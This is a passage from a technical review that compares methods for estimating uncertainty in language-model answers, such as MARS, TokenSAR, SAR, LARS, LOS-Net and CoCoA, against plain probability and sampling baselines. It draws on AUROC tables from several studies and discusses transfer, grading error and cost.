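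Binz and colleagues tested two image-reading models, two datasets and three ways of retrieving passages. In the last column of the table, the scorer had trained on the other dataset. The figures are average AUROCs over the 12 combinations:

| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LARS, retrained | 0.843 | 0.709 |
| LeMUQ | 0.880 | 0.767 |

LeMUQ beat retrained LARS in all 12 combinations when the training and test datasets matched, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. But predictive entropy from ten samples, which needs no training, averaged 0.752 on the same tests. When the training labels came from a different dataset, retrained LARS fell below that average and LeMUQ was only slightly above it. LARS as originally released, with no retraining for images, averaged 0.730.

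Transfer between the two image-reading models was also uneven. LeMUQ did better than LARS when it trained on LLaVA's answers and scored Qwen3's (0.828 against 0.780), but worse when the two were swapped (0.699 against 0.776). Removing the ordinary probabilities, computed with both image and passage, lowered LeMUQ's average only from 0.880 to 0.874. The text and the three altered versions evidently contain most of the information in the ordinary probabilities.

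Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, took the opposite approach and removed the text from the scorer's input. Their scorer, LOS-Net, has about a million parameters. At each position it receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in order, the probability of the written token, and that token's rank among the candidates. It can therefore distinguish a token with probability 0.5 and one strong alternative from a token with the same probability and only unlikely alternatives, which surprisal can't do.

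They proved that LOS-Net can approximate any scoring rule of the form

$$R=\sum_{i:\,\kappa_i\ge T} g_i,$$

in which a token contributes a value $g_i$ only if its confidence value $\kappa_i$ reaches a threshold $T$. This covers the mean, minimum and maximum token probability, as well as hard selection based on the probabilities. It doesn't cover TokenSAR or MARS, because all three quantities can depend on the probabilities but not on the words.

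Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LOS-Net on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On multi-fact questions and questions about film roles, its AUROC averaged 0.738, while the best untrained score in each case averaged 0.678. A version given only the written tokens' probabilities and ranks reached 0.701, so the other candidates' probabilities added more than training did. The gains were much larger when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the AUROC for Mistral-7B rising from 0.62 to 0.95.

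LOS-Net also transferred poorly. Without further training, it didn't beat simple probability scores at finding errors on new datasets or by new models. After less than a minute of extra training on the new data, it beat the best untrained score in 30 of 36 cases. Since LOS-Net doesn't take the words as input, reading the text can't be the only reason trained scorers transfer poorly. The relation between probabilities and errors must also vary between tasks or models.

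Several later methods give summaries of the probabilities to a classifier. *HALT* (2026) treats the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position as a time series, and one of its features tracks sudden changes in how close the written token's probability is to that of its likeliest alternative. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the mean, minimum and spread of the log-probabilities, among other features, with variants of semantic entropy. Such summaries no longer show which word was uncertain. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines existing uncertainty scores with the model's record on similar questions. LARS may be learning implicitly, from the question's text, how well the model does on such questions.

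Other researchers have also assumed that some words matter more than others, but have tried to learn which ones. *GENUINE* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) converts each sentence of an answer into a tree of grammatical relations and joins the trees at their roots. It attaches to each word its probability, its entropy and, for open models, its hidden state. A neural network then merges the words into fewer and fewer groups, learning from labelled answers how much each word should contribute to each group. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC that is, in the best case, 29% higher than that of methods based on semantic entropy.

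They use grammar because, they argue, words near the root of the tree usually matter more to the meaning. But those words may not be the most relevant to the question. In "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare", the root is "written", and the name that answers the question is further down. Training can correct for this, but the tree contains only the answer's words, so any information about the question has to come from the hidden states.

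*MTRE* (2025), a method for models that take images as input, keeps the tokens' contributions separate. A small trained network uses the logits at each position to estimate whether the answer is truthful, and the method adds up these estimates, typically over the first ten tokens. A developer can see which token made the answer look doubtful, as with a relevance-weighted sum, but the method misses any error that first appears after the tenth token.

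## Whether the gains hold across models, tasks and baselines

When Bakman and colleagues introduced MARS, it beat the length-normalised score in all 45 of their comparisons. Yaldiz and colleagues tested it again in their paper on LARS, this time next to TokenSAR and on models trained for chat or to follow instructions. With the inventors of MARS on the team, they had no reason to make it look bad, although they did have a new method to promote. These are the AUROCs for single answers to TriviaQA questions:

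| Model | Length-normalised | MARS | TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.697 | 0.751 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.728 |
| **Mean** | **0.690** | **0.715** | **0.740** |

MARS gained 0.054 with Llama-2-7b and lost 0.014 with Llama-2-13b. TokenSAR gained with every model, by 0.025 to 0.073.

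The loss with Llama-2-13b is surprising because MARS had its largest single-answer gain on TriviaQA (0.058) with that model in the original experiments. Those experiments used the base model and the re-test used the chat version, so the gain may depend on how a model phrases its answers.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tested three more question sets. The next table gives the average change in AUROC over the five models when the weights replace length normalisation, for single answers and for semantic entropy with five samples:

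| Questions | MARS, single answer | TokenSAR, single answer | MARS, semantic entropy | TokenSAR, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +0.025 | +0.050 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Natural Questions | +0.008 | +0.025 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| WebQA | +0.001 | +0.014 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| GSM8K | −0.009 | +0.028 | 0.000 | +0.008 |

TokenSAR improved the single-answer score in all 20 combinations of model and question set. MARS improved it in 14, but with Llama-2-13b it made the score worse on all four sets. TokenSAR scored better than MARS in 16 combinations and worse in three. This weakens the case for judging relevance against the question, because MARS uses a model that grades answers, while TokenSAR only compares sentences. However, the two methods also use different formulas, so the test doesn't establish that the grading model caused MARS's weaker results.

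Neither weighting method changed the results much when used inside semantic entropy. Someone who already draws five answers and groups them by meaning can leave the weights out, and may not need token probabilities either. A measure that uses only the similarity among the five answers averaged 0.813 on TriviaQA, slightly above semantic entropy with any of the three formulas. On GSM8K, the same measure scored 0.599, lower than TokenSAR with a single answer (0.626).

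Yaldiz and colleagues also compared the weights on their translated versions of TriviaQA, using answers from Llama-3-8B. TokenSAR raised the AUROC of predictive entropy by 0.028 in Turkish, 0.048 in German and 0.049 in Spanish. MARS raised it by 0.018 in German and 0.022 in Spanish, but by only 0.003 in Turkish, whose grammar is much less like English.

### Against the better of two plain scores

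These comparisons all use length normalisation as the baseline and omit the plain sum of surprisals. Lin and colleagues included both baselines when they compared TokenSAR with CSL, but they used a version of TokenSAR that ignores the question. On TriviaQA, TokenSAR scored below the plain sum for all three models, by 0.001 to 0.006. On CoQA and Natural Questions, it scored above the better baseline for every model, by 0.001 to 0.016. Its average lead over the better baseline was 0.003 across all nine combinations of model and dataset.

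Duan and colleagues reported the same small lead in their own results, using different models and graders. But in Cao and colleagues' test on short factual answers, TokenSAR did worse than sequence probability by 0.041.

A gain of 0.050 over the length-normalised score on TriviaQA is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' results on the same dataset, where TokenSAR and the length-normalised score were practically equal. The two groups used models of the same families and sizes:

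| Model | Lin: length-normalised | Lin: TokenSAR | Yaldiz: length-normalised | Yaldiz: TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 13B | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.655 | 0.728 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.722 | 0.747 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.628 | 0.688 |

The most likely explanation is the style of the answers. Lin and colleagues largely followed Kuhn and colleagues' procedure, which produces very short answers on TriviaQA, while Yaldiz and colleagues prompted for a full sentence. Sentences contain filler, which distorts an average over tokens, and the weights can correct for this. The comparison doesn't isolate answer style, because the graders also differed and training for chat may itself have made the token probabilities less informative. Still, the gap between the two groups is at least twice as large as any improvement from TokenSAR. If style is the main cause, asking the model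 for only the answer would help more than weighting the tokens of a longer response.

Weighting can't help when the answer is a single token, because that token gets all the weight. If a model answers just "Venus" with a probability of 0.40, the length-normalised score, TokenSAR, MARS and CSL all equal its surprisal, 0.92.

A large share of single-token answers in a benchmark limits how much any weighting can improve AUROC. If 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones are single tokens, 64% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of two single-token answers, and weighting doesn't change their order. To raise the overall AUROC by 0.02, weighting would have to gain almost 0.06 on the remaining 36% of pairs. A small gain on TriviaQA may therefore be due more to the length of its answers than to a weakness in the method.

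### The June 2026 benchmark

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 uncertainty methods on newer models. Of the relevance-weighted scores for whole answers, they tested only MARS, though their survey of the field lists SAR, TokenSAR, LARS, CSL and Focus. They used two small models from the Qwen3 family (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and two from Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems with automatic tests. The models first answered directly, then in a second round wrote out their reasoning before answering.

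The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models, with perplexity in place of the length-normalised score. The last column shows the degree score, which measures how similar sampled answers are to one another and was one of the two best methods overall.

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | MARS | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, direct | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.777 |
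| GSM8K, direct | 0.572 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.566 |
| HumanEval, direct | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.562 |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.848 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.667 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.812 |
| HumanEval, with reasoning | 0.540 | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.549 |

On TriviaQA without reasoning, the task closest to the one MARS was designed for, the weights made no useful difference. With Llama-3.2-1B, for example, MARS scored 0.626, perplexity 0.628 and sequence probability 0.618. The published margin of error is about 0.007. MARS's score ranged from 0.007 above perplexity with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.022 below it with Llama-3.2-3B.

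Across 24 combinations of model, task and answering style, MARS beat perplexity in 14 and sequence probability in only five. On GSM8K with reasoning, MARS beat perplexity by 0.023, but sequence probability beat MARS by 0.044. Length probably explains this, as it did in the UQAC experiments, where wrong solutions tended to be longer. MARS can't use length as a signal because its weights always sum to 1.

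MARS had its largest leads over perplexity on HumanEval, but these leads are also the least convincing. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, and MARS trailed perplexity by 0.084 for one of the models. There is also little reason to expect a small model that learned relevance from trivia questions to identify which tokens matter in a Python function.

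The choice of language model mattered far more than the relevance weights. With Qwen3-4B answering TriviaQA directly, sequence probability scored 0.847 and agreement between samples scored 0.757. With Llama-3.2-3B, sequence probability scored only 0.597 and agreement scored 0.836. Someone who chose the better method on one of these models and used it on the other would lose far more than MARS has gained in any of these tests.

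Reasoning widened the gap between token-based scores and sampling. On GSM8K, agreement between samples rose from 0.566 to 0.812. Ou and colleagues suggest that sampled reasoning shows disagreements about the steps as well as the answer, and that its varying length and style add noise to token probabilities.

The benchmark also included CoT-UQ, Zhang and Zhang's method for scoring keywords in the reasoning. CoT-UQ had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70 in the original experiments. In the benchmark, the three versions that use token probabilities averaged 0.49 to 0.51 on TriviaQA and 0.50 to 0.52 on GSM8K, which is no better than guessing. Ou and colleagues suspect that such methods are sensitive to response format and implementation details. Model size may also matter, since CoT-UQ relies on the model to pick out its own keywords and the original experiments used models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

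MARS often had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than perplexity, but a low ECE in one setting doesn't show that MARS is well calibrated in general. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, its ECE was 0.887 when the model answered directly and 0.041 when it reasoned first. The model solved roughly 2% of the problems when it answered directly, yet its token probabilities were high. With reasoning it solved roughly 70%, which happened to be close to its token probabilities.

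### Translation, summaries and mathematics

Answers to trivia questions usually have one key phrase. A translation or a summary doesn't, since nearly every content word can be right or wrong. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, included full SAR in a test on question answering, translation into English from French and German, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. These are the average PRRs over the three models:

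| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.394 | 0.336 | 0.298 |
| Perplexity | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.366 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.453 | 0.430 | 0.164 |
| Full SAR | 0.537 | 0.523 | 0.176 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.377 |

Full SAR beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, which agrees with Duan and colleagues' main result. It did worse than perplexity in all nine, although perplexity needs only one answer and no helper model. On summaries, SAR's PRR was about half of perplexity's.

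The token weights may not have caused the loss. Vashurin and colleagues point out that SAR and semantic entropy average over several sampled answers, so they measure how uncertain the model is about the question. But the user sees one answer, and the average can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In this test, the graded answer was the most probable of the samples.

CoCoA avoids the averaging. It takes the uncertainty of the answer that the user sees and multiplies it by how much that answer differs from the other samples:

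$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = U(s_*)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(1-g(s_*,s_j)\big),$$

where $s_*$ is the answer, $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the samples and $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. With perplexity's score for $U(s_*)$, all tokens have equal weight. The similarity model is a version of RoBERTa-large, as in SAR's main experiments. CoCoA beat full SAR in all nine combinations, so an unweighted score and a simple measure of agreement were enough to overtake it. Nobody in this comparison put a relevance-weighted score in the place of $U(s_*)$, which would be the natural way to find out whether weights still add something.

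*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes full SAR as a baseline for mathematics. The AUROCs below are for worked solutions to three sets of problems, of which GSM8K is the easiest and DeepScaleR the hardest.

| Model and problems | Log-likelihood | Semantic entropy | Full SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.690 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.446 |
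| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepScaleR | 0.538 | 0.463 | 0.431 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.722 | 0.556 | 0.602 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.554 | 0.629 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR | 0.528 | 0.677 | 0.730 |

With the 1-billion-parameter model, SAR was at or below chance on every set. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was well above chance and beat log-likelihood on the two harder sets. A low success rate does not explain SAR's failures. SAR was no better than chance on GSM8K with the small model, which solved 44% of the problems, and it did best on DeepScaleR with the larger model, which solved only 25%.

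Semantic entropy changed in the same direction as SAR between the two models, so the sampled solutions probably cause most of the change. Zhang and colleagues warn that both methods were designed for short answers and that their scores are not directly comparable with scores for one long solution.

Their own method, TokUR, weights all tokens equally and is meant to improve the measurement for each one. It adds small random changes to the model's attention layers, averages the resulting predictions, and sums the entropy of that average over the solution. This version had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84 with the small model and 0.81 to 0.85 with the larger one. Some of that performance may again come from length, since the score is a sum over all the tokens.

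### How the grading affects the comparison

All these figures depend on which answers are graded as correct. Lin and colleagues checked 720 automatic grades against human ones. GPT-3.5, the only grader in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, matched the human grade on 96.6% of TriviaQA answers but only 85.8% of Natural Questions answers. Llama-2-70B matched about as often, at 95.0% and 86.7%.

If a grader's mistakes are random, they shrink the differences between methods without changing the order. Suppose half of the answers are right and the grader gets a fraction $e$ of the verdicts wrong, whatever the answer. The measured AUROC, $A'$, then relates to the true one, $A$, by

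$$A'-0.5=(1-2e)(A-0.5).$$

With 14% of verdicts wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.72, and a true gain of 0.05 as 0.036. This could partly explain why gains look smaller on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA.

Mistakes that depend on answer length do more damage because some scores also depend on length. Word overlap is the clearest case. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris", three models reply correctly at different lengths, and each word is one token with a probability of 0.9.

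| Answer | Rouge-L overlap | Summed surprisal | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the grader marks the second and third answers wrong, and at 0.3 it marks only the third wrong. The plain sum gives longer answers more uncertainty, so at either threshold it predicts the grader's mistakes perfectly and gets credit for detecting errors that don't exist. The length-normalised score gives all three answers 0.11, as does any relevance weighting whose weights sum to 1. A grader that favoured long, detailed answers would make the plain sum look worse than it is.

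This casts some doubt on one result that counted against TokenSAR. Duan and colleagues found that the plain sum did almost as well on chat models, but they graded answers by word overlap, which may have favoured the sum. Word-overlap grading can't explain all of the sum's success, though, because Lin and colleagues graded with two language models and the plain sum still came out ahead on TriviaQA.

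### What the gains cost, and where nobody has looked

The plain scores need no computation beyond generating the answer, so weighting must improve on them to justify even a little extra computation. MARS adds an estimated 1.5%, which hardly matters, but its gain disappeared on the newer models. Cao and colleagues measured 17% extra running time for TokenSAR. That may be worthwhile for sentence-length answers from a chat model if the alternative is the length-normalised score, but it is harder to justify for an average lead of 0.003 over whichever plain score works better.

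A few hundred labelled answers from the intended use would often show which plain score that is. The same labels could also be used to choose attention heads for CSL or to train LARS. Both methods need more labels, but they gained more than TokenSAR when the labels matched the task.

Sampling five more answers means generating about six times as much text, and comparing them takes extra time. But in Ou and colleagues' tests with reasoning, agreement between samples beat MARS by about 0.2 on both TriviaQA and GSM8K. No method of weighting a single answer's tokens has produced a gain close to that size on those models.

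Another baseline is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct, which seems to work better with better models. Yaldiz and colleagues showed each model its sampled answers and asked whether the main one was correct. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.616 for Llama-2-7b and 0.842 for Llama-3-8b, where MARS reached 0.799. In the June 2026 benchmark, a similar question gave 0.858 with Qwen3-4B, higher than every token score, but 0.487 with Llama-3.2-3B. A developer would have to test the method on the model they plan to use.

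It is unclear how well these findings carry over to the strongest current models. None of these five re-tests ran a relevance-weighted score on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues included the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but they accessed it through an online service and tested only methods that need just the text. Weighting could be less useful for larger models if their answers are shorter or their wording is more predictable, or more useful if they add more explanation around each answer.

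The second gap is language coverage. The Turkish, German and Spanish results come from a single model tested on translated English trivia, and the translation tests were all into English. None of the five groups scored answers in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.
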